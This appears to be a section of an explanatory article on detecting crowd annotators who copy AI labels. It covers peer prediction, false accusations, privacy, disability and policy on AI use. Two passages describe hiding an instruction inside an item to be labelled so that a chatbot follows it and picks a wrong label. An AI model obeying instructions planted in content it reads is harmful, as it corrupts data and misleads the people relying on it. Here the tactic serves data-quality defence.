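A bounded response contains no writing style to analyse and requires no pasting or typing. Prolific's text check covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved bounded responses. The agent check covers every type of question, but it is designed to detect automated browsing, not a person who asks a chatbot for advice and then clicks a button.

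A labelling page can record possible signs of AI use, such as an annotator copying the output or switching tabs before each answer. An organiser could also take an output whose correct label is obvious and hide in it an instruction to choose a different label, which a chatbot might follow. None of these methods catches an annotator who photographs the screen with a phone.

An organiser also can't assume that someone who uses AI for comments uses it for labels. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of other participants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, so many of the suspected users had probably clicked an answer themselves without reading carefully.

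### Comparing annotators with each other

Peer prediction scores people's answers without an answer key, by measuring how closely they are related to other people's answers. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues adapt it to find annotators who copy an AI. For harmful-or-harmless labels, it works as follows:

1. The organiser has an AI label the outputs and sorts them into two groups, those the AI calls harmful and those it calls harmless.
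2. For each output that an annotator labelled, the organiser picks a random colleague who labelled it too. If their labels match, the annotator gains a point.
3. The organiser then picks a random output from the same group that the colleague also labelled. If the colleague's label on this output matches the annotator's label on the original one, the annotator loses a point.
4. The organiser averages the points within each group, then combines the two averages in proportion to the groups' sizes.

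Step 3 removes agreement that would occur even if the annotator hadn't read the output. Sorting by the AI's label removes agreement that comes only from copying that AI.

Suppose the organiser's AI calls 100 outputs harmless. Two careful annotators each flag 20 of them, and 15 of those are the same. They agree on 90 outputs, because both flag 15 and both pass 75. Their labels on two different outputs match 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Each annotator's score is the difference, 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22.

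Someone who copies the organiser's AI passes all 100 outputs. They agree with a careful annotator on 80 of them, but their label on one output also matches the careful annotator's label on a different output 80% of the time, so the score is 0. The table also includes people who copy a different AI, which flags 10 of the 100 outputs, including 5 that the careful annotator flags.

| Annotator | Colleague | Match on the same output | Match on different outputs | Score |
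| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | Careful | 90% | 68% | 0.22 |
| Copies the organiser's AI | Careful | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Copies the organiser's AI | Copies the organiser's AI | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Copies a different AI | Careful | 80% | 74% | 0.06 |
| Copies a different AI | Copies the same different AI | 100% | 82% | 0.18 |

The last row shows that if many annotators use the same AI and the organiser checks against a different one, they score almost as well as careful annotators. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with each AI that annotators might be using and keeping the lowest score.

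The method also can't detect occasional copying. An annotator who copied the organiser's AI on 5.5% of labels would score about 0.21 instead of 0.22, while chance typically moves a score based on 100 outputs by about 0.05.

### Assumptions and results

Zhang and colleagues prove that no form of cheating can raise an annotator's score more than slightly if the organiser's AI labels account for nearly all of the relationship between the copied labels and the truth, and among the copied labels themselves. Their tests, described earlier, showed that this condition usually doesn't hold, even when all the AI answers come from the same LLM.

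A weaker assumption is enough to detect simple cheating, where an annotator copies the AI or guesses on some items without considering them first. The assumption is that, among items with the same AI label, two careful annotators' answers are more closely related than two copiers' answers, or than a copier's and a careful annotator's. This held in their data when the organiser took the AI labels from the same model the copiers used. The assumption doesn't cover annotators who form an opinion and then let a chatbot change it, or who ask a chatbot only about hard cases.

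They tested the method on two datasets. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments from August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, Prolific workers and experts had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers replaced some of the annotators with simulated ones. Up to 20% of annotators then copied GPT-4 on every item, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. GPT-4 also supplied the organiser's labels.

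The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Peer prediction without AI labels | Peer prediction with AI labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
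| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Adding AI labels made a large difference for preferences but only a small one for harmful comments, which are closer to a safety evaluation. The older methods did well when few annotators copied and got worse as copying spread. The organiser usually needed AI labels for only half of the items to beat peer prediction without them.

These conditions are favourable, because real annotators probably copy only some labels and use several different AIs. The method also assumes that human judgement is the standard. If the AI is better than the annotators, the method may reward mistakes that people share.

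### False accusations and privacy

A detection method that scores well can still lead to many false accusations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators copy everything, and a method ranks a careful annotator above a copier 85% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that catches 25 of the copiers also flags about 67 careful annotators, so nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would be innocent.

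Peer prediction could also be unfair to people with unusual views. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it undervalues an annotator who recognises a slur that few others know. Someone should therefore review a low-scoring annotator's work rather than dismiss them automatically. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies. This makes sense because a few workers account for most AI use, but a person with unusual views might score low in every study.

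Some organisers already penalise annotators on weak evidence. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, the most common signs were AI-like writing and unusually fast work. About 39% had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers and 16% had withheld payment. A rejection can also keep someone from getting future work. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with an approval rate above 98%, so two rejections in 100 submissions would have disqualified someone.

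Accused annotators may have little chance to defend themselves. The document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to say why they suspect AI, because explaining would make AI use easier to hide. The concern is reasonable, but an innocent person can't answer an accusation without knowing its basis. An organiser could instead have the annotator label a few new outputs under supervision.

Closer monitoring would give better evidence but would intrude more on annotators' privacy. Keystroke logs record everything a person types on the page, including text they delete. Screen recordings can capture private messages, and Xu and Malkin recommend them only as a last resort. A locked-down browser, like those some universities use for exams, collects less but doesn't stop someone from using a phone. For a small calibration sample, paying people to work in a supervised office may be simpler.

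### Language and disability

Some AI use helps people do the work without making the judgement for them. The rules Cox describes forbid reviewers from using even Grammarly or AI translation when reviewing work or writing comments. This ban makes chatbot-written comments easier to spot, but a grammar checker can't change whether an annotator labels a text harmful or harmless. Translation is riskier, because it can soften an insult or lose a double meaning. Hiring people who read the language well avoids this problem better than banning translation.

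Obstacles to AI use can also shut out disabled annotators. Screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people, can't read text inside an image unless the page includes a description of it. They may also read out an instruction hidden in white text to catch AI, and a blind annotator who follows it would appear to have used AI. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) found that AI agents answered questions about images much less accurately when the researchers removed informative labels and descriptions from the page's code, but blind people rely on those descriptions too.

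### Banning AI or recording its use

Researchers disagree about whether to ban crowd workers from using AI. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 14 of 120 respondents said workers should never use it, while 61 described situations in which some use might be acceptable, most often to polish language.

Recording AI use is useful mainly because the evaluator then knows which labels to treat with caution. In the earlier example, annotators copied 30% of 1,000 calibration labels from the rater, which moved the corrected harmful-output rate from 10% to 11.05%. If the evaluator knew which 300 labels were copied, new annotators could redo them and remove the bias. Dropping them would be worse, because if annotators had asked the AI mainly about hard outputs, the remaining 700 would be easier than the full set and the rater would look more accurate than it is.

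Asking annotators to report their AI use relies on their honesty. Xu and Malkin told participants that admitting AI use wouldn't affect their pay, but none of the 150 people on Prolific admitted it, including the five flagged by records of pasted text. An organiser can instead build a chatbot into the labelling page and log each question, but annotators could still use a different chatbot. Allowing AI may also lead annotators to use it more, which would increase its influence on the labels.

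Whether to ban AI or allow limited use probably depends on what the labels are for. A ban makes most sense for the calibration sample, which has to be independent of AI to reveal the automated rater's errors and is often small enough to supervise. Supervision would cost much more for a large training set, so it is probably better to allow limited help there, such as looking up an unfamiliar term with AI, and record it.
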